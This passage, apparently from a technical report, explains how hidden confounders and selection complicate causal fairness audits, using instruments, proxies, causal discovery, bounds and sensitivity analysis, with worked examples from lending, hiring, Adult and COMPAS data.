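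Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 creditworthy people who want a loan, and 500 of them in group 0 but only 200 in group 1 apply to a bank. The bank approves 80% of the creditworthy applicants in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity among applicants. But it lends to 40% of the creditworthy people in group 0 and 16% of those in group 1.

For a claim about how the bank decides, the relevant population is everyone who applies, including the people it refuses. A claim about access to credit should also cover people who could have applied. Whether the bank is responsible for the missing applicants depends on why they stayed away. If its staff discouraged them, an audit of applicants alone misses the discrimination, but the low number of applications may be harmless if a competitor offered them cheaper loans. An auditor cannot tell these explanations apart using application records,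 but might be able to by surveying people who did not apply.

Claims about being born into a different group are a reason to study the whole population, where birth sex is close to random. Among applicants, the ignorability condition under selection may fail. But most people have never applied for a particular loan or sat the LSAT, so the analyst has few of the features these claims concern.

Qiu and colleagues note that selection can create confounding among the people in the data, as in the coin example, so narrowing the claim to those people does not automatically solve the problem. The narrower claim is easier to defend if A, as the analyst defines it, does not affect who enters the data. The randomised names meet this condition because the researchers assign them after choosing the vacancies. Race from birth usually does not, because it can affect who applies.

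The applicant population may also change. If the bank adopts a fairer rule and more people from group 1 apply as a result, last year's applicants no longer represent the people to whom the bank will apply the rule. A correction that exactly recovers last year's answer could then be wrong for next year's applicants, so the bank would need to repeat the audit with the new pool.

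## Can other variables or a learned graph make up for a hidden confounder?

An analyst who never measured a confounder can sometimes still get an exact answer by using an instrument, a fully observed mediator or a pair of proxies. Each method replaces the assumption of no hidden confounder with other assumptions about the causal graph. If the analyst doesn't know the graph, they can try to learn it from data with an algorithm, including where the hidden confounders are.

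### Instruments

An instrument, like the random assignment of bail judges discussed earlier, affects the outcome only through the treatment (the variable whose effect the analyst wants to know) and shares no hidden cause with the outcome.

In a fairness audit, an instrument can help most with estimating a mediator's effect. In the earlier linear model, an unrecorded factor U raised both a test score M and a first-year grade Y. The regression estimate of M's effect on Y was therefore 1.5 instead of 1, which made the estimated direct effect of group membership −0.5 instead of 0. Now suppose a lottery gives some students free coaching, and the winners' test scores and grades are both 0.6 higher. The lottery is unrelated to U, so the effect of the test score on grades is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. Group membership raises the test score by 1 and has a total effect on grades of 1, so its direct effect is 1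 − 1 × 1 = 0, which is correct.

This works only if coaching affects grades through the test score alone. If it also teaches study habits that raise grades by another 0.3, the ratio becomes 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 and the analyst again estimates a direct effect of −0.5. The analyst could not detect this mistake from data on these four variables.

The calculation also assumes that the test score has the same effect on everyone. Without an assumption like this, an instrument usually identifies only the average effect among people whose treatment it changes, as Sun and Zhang (2026) explain in *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding*.

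An instrument for race or sex itself is much harder to find. It would have to change a person's race or sex and affect the outcome only through that change. Grandparents' ancestry influences a child's race, but it is also related to the family's wealth, neighbourhood and schooling. Chance at conception determines a child's sex, so sex hardly needs an instrument in the whole population. That doesn't help when some later process has selected the applicants.

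The effect of perceived race is easier to estimate. Suppose white-sounding names raise the callback rate by 3 percentage points and change the employer's perception of race in 75% of cases. In those cases, being perceived as white raises the callback rate by 3 / 0.75 = 4 points. But if the names also suggest social class, part of the 4 points may be an effect of class.

Sun and Zhang use an instrument to reconstruct the hidden confounder. They prove that, under their conditions, a learned variable matches the confounder up to an invertible transformation, as Fahrenheit matches Celsius. Adjusting for the learned variable then gives the right distribution of outcomes under each treatment. One demanding condition is that the treatment and outcome together must determine the confounder exactly. With a yes-or-no outcome such as loan repayment, the confounder could have only two values, and nothing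 else unmeasured could affect repayment. They apply their method to cigarette demand in the United States, not to fairness.

### A fully observed mediator

The front-door method applies when A affects the outcome only through a mediator M that the analyst observes. A and M must share no hidden cause, and neither must M and the outcome. A and the outcome may share one. The formula is

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | a) · Σ_a′ P(y | m, a′) · P(a′).

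The factor P(m | a) gives the effect of A on the mediator, since nothing confounds that effect. The inner sum gives the effect of the mediator on the outcome. It compares people within the same group and then averages over the groups, so the hidden cause of A and the outcome can't distort the comparison.

Suppose equally qualified people from two groups of the same size apply to a firm. Recruiters interview them and make recommendations, and managers then decide whom to hire. Family connections influence the managers, but the recruiters don't know about them. These connections are more common in group 0, and nobody records them.

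| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 80% | 50% |
| Hired if recommended | 55% | 45% |
| Hired if not recommended | 25% | 15% |
| **Hired overall** | 49% | 30% |

On average across the two groups, the firm hires 50% of people with a recommendation and 20% of people without one. The formula gives a hiring rate of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44% if everyone belonged to group 0, and 35% if everyone belonged to group 1. So group membership accounts for 9 of the 19 points, through the recommendations, and family connections account for the other 10.

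But the same table would result if connections didn't matter and the managers instead favoured group 0 by 10 points. The formula would still give 9 points, although the true effect of group membership would be 19. The front-door method assumes that A has no direct effect on the outcome, so it cannot test for direct discrimination by the managers, which is often what an audit is for.

### Two proxies for the confounder

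Nabi and Shpitser suggested measuring a good proxy when the confounder is unavailable. A single proxy usually removes only part of the bias. Suppose family wealth averages 1 unit higher in group 0, each unit adds 4 points to a child's LSAT score, and race has no other connection with the score. Group 0 then scores 4 points higher on average. The analyst has only home value, which equals wealth plus random error, and within each group the error varies as much as wealth does. Because of the error, a regression of score on race and home value gives a coefficient of 2 points per unit of home value instead of 4. Home value therefore accounts for 2 points of the gap, and the other 2 are wrongly attributed to race.

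A second proxy solves the problem. Suppose the analyst also has data on savings, which equal wealth plus their own independent error. Within each group, home value and savings vary together only because of wealth. The covariance of LSAT score with savings is 4 times the covariance of home value with savings, so each unit of wealth adds 4 points to the score. Average home value differs by 1 unit between the groups, so the difference in wealth accounts for 4 points, which is the whole gap.

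This approach, called *proximal inference*, also works without linear equations if the proxies carry enough information. For example, a confounder with three levels needs proxies with at least three levels each. One proxy must also have no effect on the outcome, and the other must not depend on A or on the first proxy, except through the confounder.

That last requirement is a problem for race. If housing discrimination leaves group 1 families with homes worth 0.5 units less than those of equally wealthy group 0 families, home values differ by 1.5 units. The method attributes 6 points to wealth and estimates that belonging to group 1 raises LSAT scores by 2 points. Many natural proxies for family advantage, such as neighbourhood and schooling, may depend on race in this way.

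### Inferring the hidden variable

Some fairness methods infer a hidden variable from the recorded ones, as the Level 2 model of Kusner and colleagues does with knowledge. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) applies this idea in LatentPre, a method that alters a dataset before training.

LatentPre enforces *justifiable fairness*, which lets a sensitive attribute influence a decision only through attributes that the analyst has declared admissible. In one example, a scholarship is awarded based on predicted academic success. Socioeconomic status is sensitive, and it influences test scores so heavily that the analyst declares them inadmissible. But blocking the scores also discards the information they contain about resilience, which the dataset does not record.

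The method works in four steps:

1. Remove every arrow from sensitive and inadmissible attributes to the outcome.
2. Add a hidden variable L, independent of the sensitive attributes, that affects the outcome and some inadmissible attributes.
3. Estimate L with an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating each person's value of L and refitting the model.
4. Generate a new dataset from the fitted model and delete L.

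The data can determine L's role only if the model has three separate signs of L. Zheng and colleagues therefore split the relevant inadmissible attributes into two sets, which serve as two of the signs, and use the outcome as the third. They assume the two sets are independent of each other given L and the other attributes.

Two signs are too few because the model has more unknowns than the data have independent frequencies. Suppose L has two values and each sign is a yes-or-no variable. With two signs, the model has 5 unknowns: the share of people with the first value of L, and the chance of a "yes" on each sign for each value of L. The data supply only 3 independent frequencies. With three signs, there are 7 unknowns and 7 independent frequencies.

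Zheng and colleagues deleted useful attributes from three datasets and ran LatentPre on what remained. Compared with the unprocessed data, discrimination fell by 75% on Adult, 50% on COMPAS and 83% on Census-KDD, while accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, fell by 0.3 to 2.6%. They measured discrimination by comparing groups' odds of a favourable prediction among people with the same admissible attributes, which does not test counterfactual fairness. They credit the fairness gain to the removed arrows rather than to L, which is there to preserve accuracy.

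L also can't represent every hidden confounder, because the model makes it independent of race or any other sensitive attribute. It could represent a hidden cause of test scores and grades, but not family wealth that differs by race. In the lending example, L represents the local economic conditions behind a zip code. In a segregated city those conditions would differ by race, and L could capture only the part of them that is unrelated to race.

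### Why a good fit does not identify the confounder

Zheng and colleagues prove that their model is identifiable "up to label swapping", except at exceptional parameter values. Suppose the fitted model divides students into 30% with L = 1, of whom 90% succeed, and 70% with L = 2, of whom 50% succeed. Swapping the labels 1 and 2 changes nothing in the data and does not harm prediction, because the two kinds of student and their success rates stay the same.

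But the result does not show what distinguishes the two kinds of student. L = 1 might mean resilience, or it might mean a writing style that both the test's markers and the university's professors like. A school might accept resilience as a reason to award a scholarship but reject writing style. The proof also assumes that the model's structure is correct. No other parameter values in that structure fit equally well, but a different structure might.

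The earlier linear model is an example. If its noise terms are normally distributed, these two models produce exactly the same data on A, M and Y:

- **Hidden confounder, no direct effect:** M = A + U + e₁ and Y = M + U + e₂, where U, e₁ and e₂ each have variance 1.
- **Direct effect, no hidden confounder:** M = A + e₃ and Y = 1.5·M − 0.5·A + e₄, where e₃ has variance 2 and e₄ has variance 1.5.

The school treats the groups alike in one model and discriminates in the other. Both models fit the data perfectly, however many students are included.

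The law school model has a similar weakness. Suppose knowledge is lower on average in one group because of worse schools. A model that assumes knowledge is independent of race fits just as well, because it can attribute the shortfall in each score to race directly. Zheng and colleagues checked that their inferred L was nearly independent of race and sex. Since their model assumes this independence, the check mainly shows that the fitting worked.

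### What a learned graph can show

*Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, by Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), describes the main algorithms for learning a graph from data. The PC algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes a line if its two variables are independent, either overall or among people with the same values of some other variables. It then uses the pattern of independences to find colliders, which gives some of the remaining lines a direction. Greedy equivalence search (GES) instead looks for the class of graphs with the best score. Both algorithms assume there are no hidden confounders.

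Fast causal inference (FCI) drops that assumption. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) traces it to a 1995 paper by Spirtes and colleagues and describes it as designed for data with both hidden confounders and selection. FCI can sometimes prove that a hidden confounder exists. Suppose one lottery gives students coaching that raises their LSAT scores, and a separate lottery gives tutoring that raises GPAs. LSAT scores and GPAs are associated, but coaching doesn't change GPAs and tutoring doesn't change LSAT scores. If LSAT scores affected GPAs, coaching would change GPAs too. The same argument rules out the reverse, so something hidden must link LSAT scores and GPAs.

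FCI returns a *partial ancestral graph*, which summarises all the causal graphs that imply the same independences. The marks at the ends of each line show what those graphs have in common.

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X affects Y or selection; Y affects neither X nor selection |
| X ↔ Y | Neither affects the other; hidden causes link them |
| X — Y | Both affect selection |
| X o→ Y | Y does not affect X; the data leave X's role open |
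| X o–o Y | The data leave both ends open |

*A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles* (2018) explains that a circle at the end of an edge means that some of the compatible graphs have an arrowhead there and others don't. Even a plain arrow X → Y does not rule out confounding, because *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) warns that X and Y may share a hidden common cause in addition to the effect of X on Y.

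FCI leaves circles on many edges because it uses independences to determine directions, and fairness data often have few. In the earlier coin-tossing example, selection alone made group membership and talent dependent. From those data, FCI returns an edge with a circle at each end. Group might affect talent, talent might affect group, a hidden cause might affect both, or both might affect selection. Background knowledge rules out talent affecting group, but not the other three explanations.

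The standard fairness model is an extreme case because it implies no independences among its four groups of variables. If each group contains one variable, FCI keeps all six lines and leaves a circle at both ends of each.

Experiments can settle some of these cases. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* (2025) shows that certain patterns of selection look the same as a hidden confounder until the analyst adds data from further interventions. No such data exist for an intervention that changes a person's race from birth.

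### Fairness methods for partly known graphs

Fairness researchers have developed methods for graphs with some unknown directions, but the three below all assume that there are no hidden confounders.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, by Zuo, Wei and colleagues, sorts variables into definite descendants of A (variables downstream of it), possible descendants and definite non-descendants. A predictor that uses only definite non-descendants is counterfactually fair if the graph is right, but it can be inaccurate. In simulations with 10 variables, its root-mean-square error was 1.14, compared with 0.64 for a predictor that used everything except A. Adding the possible descendants lowered the error to 1.03 but introduced a little unfairness.

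The uncertain category disappears if nothing in the graph causes A. Every line that touches A must then point away from it. If A → B and an undirected line joins B to C, but no line joins A to C, then the line between B and C must point to C. Otherwise B would be a collider, which the algorithm would already have detected. Zuo and colleagues apply this rule to data about 395 students, with sex as A. In the learned graph, sex has only four descendants: weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out and study time. A predictor that leaves these out has an unfairness of exactly zero, but this result follows from the graph, so it is not an independent test of the graph.

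They assume no hidden confounders and no selection because discovery algorithms perform poorly otherwise. They leave partial ancestral graphs to future work. The earlier example of applicants' test results showed how selection can make an unfair input look safe.

Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, keep all the variables and limit the worst-case unfairness across the graphs in the learned class. On Adult, this reduced measured unfairness from 0.193 to 0.043 and accuracy from 78.7% to 75.3%. But they learned the class with the PC algorithm, then drew the "true" graph for the evaluation at random from that class. The evaluation therefore shows that the method handles unknown arrow directions, but doesn't show that it would work if PC had missed a hidden confounder.

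*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, by Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), audits an existing classifier. It resamples the data many times, learns a class of graphs from each sample, and calculates for each graph how often predictions change when A changes, which gives a range instead of a single number.

When the algorithm had no background knowledge, this audit found no discrimination on Adult, but with high uncertainty. After the researchers specified that age, race, sex and native country come before the other variables, it found, with high confidence, unfairness against women. In a simulation, about 60% of unfavourable predictions changed. Forbidding a single arrow from A reduced that share to 0.3%, and the range stayed narrow.

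A narrow range can therefore give false reassurance. For one COMPAS classifier, the audit found that 28.8% of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have received the opposite prediction had they been Black. The 95% interval, which ran from 28.8% to 28.8%, covers disagreement among the learned graphs, none of which contains a hidden variable. The researchers state that they assume no hidden variables, and their discovery algorithm also assumes no selection.

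### When discovery algorithms disagree

In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran PC, GES and FCI on the same variables from the Adult data and looked for paths from race, sex, age and marital status to salary.

- **PC** found an arrow from sex to salary and several indirect routes, through marital status, relationship, type of employer and working hours.
- **GES** found a sparser graph with a direct path from sex to salary but no directed path from race.
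- **FCI** found only one fully directed path to salary from these four attributes, which started at marital status. It left most of the other relationships unresolved.

FCI considers explanations that PC and GES rule out in advance, so its result doesn't contradict the path from sex to salary. The differences between PC and GES are more informative, because the two algorithms would return the same class of graphs if they had unlimited data and their assumptions were true. Either an assumption is false or the data are too limited to settle the graph. At least one assumption is doubtful, since fixed rules about hours and earnings determined who was included in the Adult data.

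Zanna and colleagues argue that an audit should report such disagreement as a finding. "No race-related causal pathway was identified under this specification" is a much weaker claim than "race does not affect income", and the qualification may not reach the people who act on the audit. Zanna and colleagues propose attaching a six-part *Causal Card* to each fairness claim. The parts are shown here with shortened versions of their entries for Adult.

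| Part of the card | Entry for Adult |
|---|---|
| Context and claim | Whether race, sex, age or marital status has an identifiable causal path to salary |
| Causal models considered | Graphs from PC, GES and FCI |
| Assumptions and omissions | Only fully directed paths count; the data omit discrimination, inherited wealth and unequal access to education |
| Stability | The paths depend on the algorithm |
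| Status of the claim | Assumption-sensitive or unresolved |
| Response | Make no categorical claim about discrimination from any single graph |

Each claim has its own status, so one graph can support a stable claim about sex and leave a claim about race unresolved. An unresolved claim does not automatically justify inaction. Zanna and colleagues say uncertainty may be a reason for extra precaution if the possible harm is serious. They also recognise that an institution could exaggerate uncertainty to delay fixing a problem.

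A Causal Card records uncertainty without reducing it, and nobody has yet tested whether auditors or managers would use one well. Zanna and colleagues give no general rule for which models are plausible enough to compare, and that choice can determine the result. An auditor who ran only PC and GES on the Adult data would find a direct path from sex to salary both times and could call the claim stable. Adding FCI, the only one of the three that allows for hidden confounders, leaves the claim unresolved. The card is therefore informative only if the auditor explains why each model is on it and whether any of them allows for hidden confounders and selection.

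## What can be concluded when the data fit several answers?

When several causal models fit the data, an analyst can report the lowest and highest values that any of them gives for an effect. These values are called bounds. If both are above zero, the effect is positive whichever of the models is right.

### The simplest case

Suppose two groups of equal size apply for a benefit, and 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 succeed. Hidden confounding may be of any form and strength. The average causal effect is the success rate if everyone belonged to group 1, minus the rate if everyone belonged to group 0.

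The data determine each rate for only half of the people. If everyone belonged to group 1, the people already in it would succeed 60% of the time, but the rate for the people now in group 0 could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall rate would therefore lie between 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. By the same reasoning, the rate if everyone belonged to group 0 lies between 0.2 and 0.7. The effect is between 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

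Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues (2014), in *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects*, credit these bounds to Robins (1989) and Manski (1990). For any outcome that runs from 0 to 1, the range of possible effects is exactly 1 wide and contains zero, so the data alone cannot show even the direction of the effect. Recording more about each person does not by itself narrow the range, because it is also 1 wide within every group of people who share the same recorded traits.

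Assumptions do narrow the range.

| Assumption | What it means here | Range of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | | −0.4 to 0.6 |
| Monotone selection | If everyone belonged to the same group, the people now in group 1 would do at least as well as the people now in group 0 | −0.4 to 0.2 |
| Monotone response | Nobody would do worse in group 1 than in group 0 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Both of these | | 0 to 0.2 |
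| Mean independence | If everyone belonged to the same group, the two sets of people would do equally well on average | 0.2 exactly |

Monotone selection limits the unknown success rates. People now in group 0 would succeed at most 60% of the time in group 1, and people now in group 1 would succeed at least 40% of the time in group 0, so the effect cannot exceed 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) describes the compatible models geometrically as a solid with flat faces, from which each assumption cuts a piece.

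Monotone response is a poor assumption for a fairness audit because it presupposes which group benefits. Monotone selection can be more useful, as in a hypothetical study from Richardson and colleagues. Of 1,400 HIV patients who chose to take the drug AZT, 500 died, as did 500 of the 600 who chose not to. Without assumptions, the drug's effect on the risk of death lies between −0.7 and 0.3. If the patients who took it were at least as ill as the others, the upper bound falls to −0.48, so the drug must have saved lives. The equivalent in an audit would be a group that is at least as well qualified as another but succeeds less often.

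### Describing every model with a few response types

Mediators and multiple causal paths make such ranges harder to work out by hand. The hidden confounder could also be anything, from a single number to a whole life history. To handle this, Balke and Pearl (1994) classify hidden factors in *Counterfactual Probabilities* only by how the outcome responds to its causes. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, only four response patterns are possible.

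| Response type | Succeeds in group 0? | Succeeds in group 1? | Share of people when the effect is largest | Share of people when the effect is smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never succeeds | No | No | 20% | 30% |
| Helped by group 1 | No | Yes | 60% | 0% |
| Hurt by group 1 | Yes | No | 0% | 40% |
| Always succeeds | Yes | Yes | 20% | 30% |

The average effect is the share helped minus the share hurt, so it is 0.6 in one model and −0.4 in the other. Both models can reproduce the observed success rates exactly. In the model with the largest effect, group 1 is 60% "helped" and 40% "never", while group 0 is 60% "helped" and 40% "always".

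To find the bounds, a computer varies the share of each type in each group to make the effect as large or as small as possible, while keeping the success rates at 60% and 40%. The rates and the effect are both sums of these shares, so this is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves. Assuming monotone response adds the constraint that nobody is "hurt".

As in Fawkes and Evans's example of the lender, randomisation would not show how group affects each person's outcome. It would show that the average effect is 0.2, but the share of people whose outcome depends on their group could be anywhere from 20% (20% helped and nobody hurt) to 100% (60% helped and 40% hurt). Assessing counterfactual fairness can therefore require bounds even when the average effect is known.

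The number of response types grows quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no outcome has 16 response types with two yes-or-no causes, 256 with three and more than 4 billion with five.

### Bounds for path-specific counterfactual fairness

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, use response types to bound many causal fairness measures with one method. The analyst chooses a set of routes π from the protected attribute to the prediction and a set of observed facts o about a person. The measure is

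P(Ŷ = y if A were a₁ along π and a₀ elsewhere | o) − P(Ŷ = y if A were a₀ | o).

A measure that includes all causal routes and doesn't condition on any facts about a person is the total effect. If it includes all routes but conditions on everything observed about the person, it tests counterfactual fairness. If it includes only indirect routes for a particular person, it measures individual indirect discrimination, which Wu and colleagues say nobody had studied before.

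The analyst must supply the causal graph, but need not assume that the equations are linear or that hidden confounders are absent. A linear programme finds the lowest and highest values compatible with the data. The analyst also sets a tolerance. With the tolerance of 0.1 used in the experiments, a prediction is fair if the whole range lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and unfair if the whole range lies above 0.1 or below −0.1. Otherwise, the data are not enough to determine whether the prediction is fair.

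Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with four yes-or-no variables. They bounded the effect along chosen routes in a version with a hidden confounder that had 100 possible values, and along all routes in a version with no hidden confounder. The table gives the results for four combinations of observed facts.

| Facts | Hidden confounder: true value | Hidden confounder: range | No hidden confounder: true value | No hidden confounder: range |
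|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | −0.45 to 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.09 | −0.56 to 0.44 | −0.06 | −0.08 to −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.06 | −0.51 to 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.46 to 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.15 |

All eight ranges contain the true value. But with a hidden confounder, every range has a width of 1 and includes zero, so the method leaves every case undecided. An analyst could get such a range without any optimisation, by taking the observed prediction rate for people as they are and letting the counterfactual rate be anything from 0 to 100%.

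Without a hidden confounder, the method finds the second case fair and the third unfair, while an older bounding method leaves both undecided. The improvement is greater for one path-specific effect averaged over everyone. Its true value is 0.179. The older method bounds it between −0.26 and 0.27, and the new method bounds it between 0.177 and 0.184.

Wu and colleagues examined eight combinations of age, education and marital status in the Adult data. Their rule classifies four as unfair, one as fair and three as undecided. The older method gives the same verdict in seven of the eight cases. That method assumes no hidden confounders, and the new ranges appear to depend on the same assumption.

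### Sampling the compatible models

Missing arrows in the graph can narrow the bounds even when confounders are hidden. If the graph satisfies the front-door conditions, for example, the range shrinks to a single value. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, prove that hidden variables with a finite number of states are enough to model any causal graph whose observed variables are discrete. But when a graph contains several independent hidden variables, their probabilities multiply, so the problem is no longer linear and can take exponentially long to solve.

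Zhang and colleagues therefore approximate the bounds by drawing many models that fit the data and recording the effect in each. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) applies this approach to fairness and adds a step that learns the graph. The method runs FCI, a discovery algorithm that allows for hidden confounders, and uses background knowledge to discard implausible graphs. It then samples models for each remaining graph and pools the results.

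They also reduce the number of hidden states. With four yes-or-no variables connected by hidden causes, each hidden variable needs at most 17 states. The four variables have 16 combinations of values, whose frequencies add up to 1, so a model has to match 15 separate frequencies plus the fairness measure. A weighted average that has to match these 16 numbers never needs more than 17 components. The limit rises to 33 states for five variables and 65 for six.

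This is far fewer than the number of response types, but the analyst no longer knows in advance how the variables respond in each state. The algorithm has to search over those responses too:

1. Start with equal probabilities for the hidden states and random responses.
2. Assign each person to a hidden state that could have produced their record, favouring the more probable states.
3. Set the responses to match these records, and choose at random any response that no record determines.
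4. Count the people in each state and draw new probabilities close to those shares.
5. Calculate the fairness measure, then return to step 2.

Rho and colleagues discard the first 2,000 rounds and keep the next 4,000. Their 95% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results.

In a test on 50,000 simulated records with four yes-or-no variables, the method's intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. The learned graph allowed for two hidden confounders, but the model that generated the data had none, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when hidden confounders are present.

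### The COMPAS results

Rho and colleagues then studied COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. The data come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which found that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants had been rated higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

Rho and colleagues give every variable two values. For example, a score above 5 out of 10 counts as high, and race is either African-American or other. The table shows their 95% intervals for effects on the chance of a high score, in percentage points.

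| Change | Direct (in reverse) | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other race to African-American | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Under 30 to over 30 | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Female to male | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The direct effect is defined for the opposite change, such as from over 30 to under 30, so the observed gap equals the spurious effect plus the indirect effect minus the direct effect.

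Rho and colleagues conclude that being older directly lowers the score. The table supports this, but their other estimates are less clear. For people under 30, the direct effect of being older is between −23.5 and 0.1 points, which just includes zero. Averaged over all defendants, it is between −0.4 and 9.8 points, which is mostly positive. ProPublica's regression offers some outside support, since defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher score, after adjusting for prior crimes and other factors.

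The results for sex are inconclusive, apart from a direct effect of exactly zero, which follows from the graph having no arrow from sex to the score. ProPublica found that women were 19.4% more likely than men to get a higher score after similar adjustments. This is a reason to doubt a graph that rules out a direct effect, though it doesn't prove there is one.

### What the race result shows

The graph also has no causal path from race to the score, so race has no direct or indirect effect on the score. In this model, changing a defendant's race never changes the score, so COMPAS is counterfactually fair by construction.

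The spurious effect then has to equal the observed disparity, because it compares the scores the two groups would receive if everyone belonged to the "other" group, and in this model those are the scores they actually received, so no bounding is needed. Even the width of the interval matches ordinary sampling error. ProPublica's main comparison covers 3,696 Black defendants and 3,518 others, and the margin of error for a difference of 25.4 points between groups of those sizes is about 2.1 points either way.

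Rho and colleagues describe the 25-point result as how much a non-African-American person's chance of a high score would have increased if that person had been African-American. Under their own graph, that increase would be zero. The 25 points are a difference between two groups of people.

Leaving out the path from race to prior criminal records is also hard to defend. Rho and colleagues include this path when they introduce their method, because a judge might treat the same behaviour more strictly in a defendant of another race, but they omit it from their COMPAS graph. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) analyses COMPAS with a graph in which race can affect prior offences, juvenile offences and the charge. For the gap between white and non-white defendants, it finds a direct effect of about 6 points, an indirect effect of 7.7 and a spurious effect of 3.8. The two studies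 define race differently, so their totals are not comparable, but in this analysis most of the gap is causal. The analysis has its own weakness, because it assumes that no hidden cause links the mediators to the score.

Rho and colleagues acknowledge that a different graph could change their conclusions. Their algorithm can pool results from several graphs, but in the COMPAS study they used only one graph for each protected attribute. Pooling would not fully solve the problem, because each graph gets equal weight. If 50 graphs fit the data and race has a large effect in only one of them, that graph supplies 2% of the pooled results, and a 95% interval could leave out all of that 2%.

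### How the prior affects the interval

Bounds cover every model compatible with the data, while a 95% interval from this kind of sampling also depends on the prior, the probabilities the analyst assigns to models before seeing the data. *Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022) explains that if the data carry no information about a quantity, its distribution after the analysis is generally the same as before, however large the sample.

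In the example with success rates of 60% and 40%, suppose the sample is so large that sampling error disappears. We still don't know how often people now in group 0 would succeed in group 1, or how often people now in group 1 would succeed in group 0.

- If the prior treats every value of each unknown rate as equally likely, the 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.29 to 0.49.
- If the prior puts each unknown rate near 50%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.18.

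The narrower interval suggests that belonging to group 1 helps, but it is narrower only because the prior changed. The data are the same, and the bounds are still −0.4 and 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the 100% interval approaches the true bounds as the sample grows, provided the prior doesn't rule out any possible value of the effect. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest sampled values to approximate the worst case, but these can still miss it when the number of draws is limited. With the narrower prior, 4,000 draws would typically span only about −0.05 to 0.25.

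The COMPAS intervals for age and sex could therefore change with a different prior. *Bayesian Causal Inference* recommends separating the quantities the data can determine from those they cannot, then openly varying the values assumed for the rest. In the example, the analyst would report the success rates as estimates and show how the effect changes with the values assumed for the unknown rates.

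### Can a spurious effect be unfair?

Rho and colleagues argue that the 25-point spurious effect should count as unfair even though race has no causal effect on the score in their graph. They give zip code as an example of a hidden factor associated with both race and the outcome. The outcome here is a score from an algorithm, which might receive a defendant's zip code or infer it from other answers, and so treat African-American defendants worse without using race itself. If the outcome were actual reoffending, they say, one could argue that an association through zip code was not unfair.

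This is a good reason not to treat a zero causal effect as proof of fairness. A company chooses what goes into its score, and it can be responsible for using a proxy even if race does not cause the proxy. But the argument shows only that a spurious effect can be unfair, not that this one is. Some of the 25 points could also come from age differences between the groups. In the hypothetical case in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, a court allows predictions to differ because of age and sex, so the spurious effect is the only part of the gap that is not a violation.

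An auditor would need to know which factors produce the 25 points. Access to the score's inputs would help, because the auditor could alter only the zip code in a defendant's file and see whether the score changes.

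## How strong must hidden confounding be to overturn a fairness claim?

Bounds that allow hidden confounding of any strength are usually too wide to support a conclusion. *Sensitivity analysis* limits the strength instead. Because the data cannot determine how strong the confounding is, the analyst assumes a level, works out the worst case at that level, and raises the level until the conclusion fails. Someone who knows the subject then judges whether confounding that strong is plausible. Kilbertus and colleagues trace the procedure back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

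In the earlier example, two equal-sized groups apply for a benefit, and 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 succeed. We can sort people into types by everything unrecorded that affects their success. Γ (gamma) is the largest factor by which any type can be more common in one group than in the other. If Γ = 1, both groups have the same mix of types, so there is no hidden confounding.

| Γ | Possible effect of belonging to group 1, in percentage points |
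|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 12 to 27 |
| 1.5 | 0 to 33 |
| 2 | −10 to 40 |
| 3 | −20 to 47 |
| No limit | −40 to 60 |

The conclusion that belonging to group 1 helps no longer holds at Γ = 1.5. Suppose a hidden trait alone decides who succeeds, so group membership has no effect, and 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 have the trait. The trait is then 1.5 times as common in group 1, and its absence is 1.5 times as common in group 0.

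A conclusion of no effect is much more fragile. Suppose 50% of each group succeed. At Γ = 1.2, the effect could be anywhere from −8 to 8 points. A claim that the effect is exactly zero fails if the analyst allows any confounding, and a claim that it is at most 5 points in either direction fails above Γ = 1.11. An auditor therefore has to state a tolerance before asking how much confounding a fairness claim can withstand.

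### Correlated noise terms

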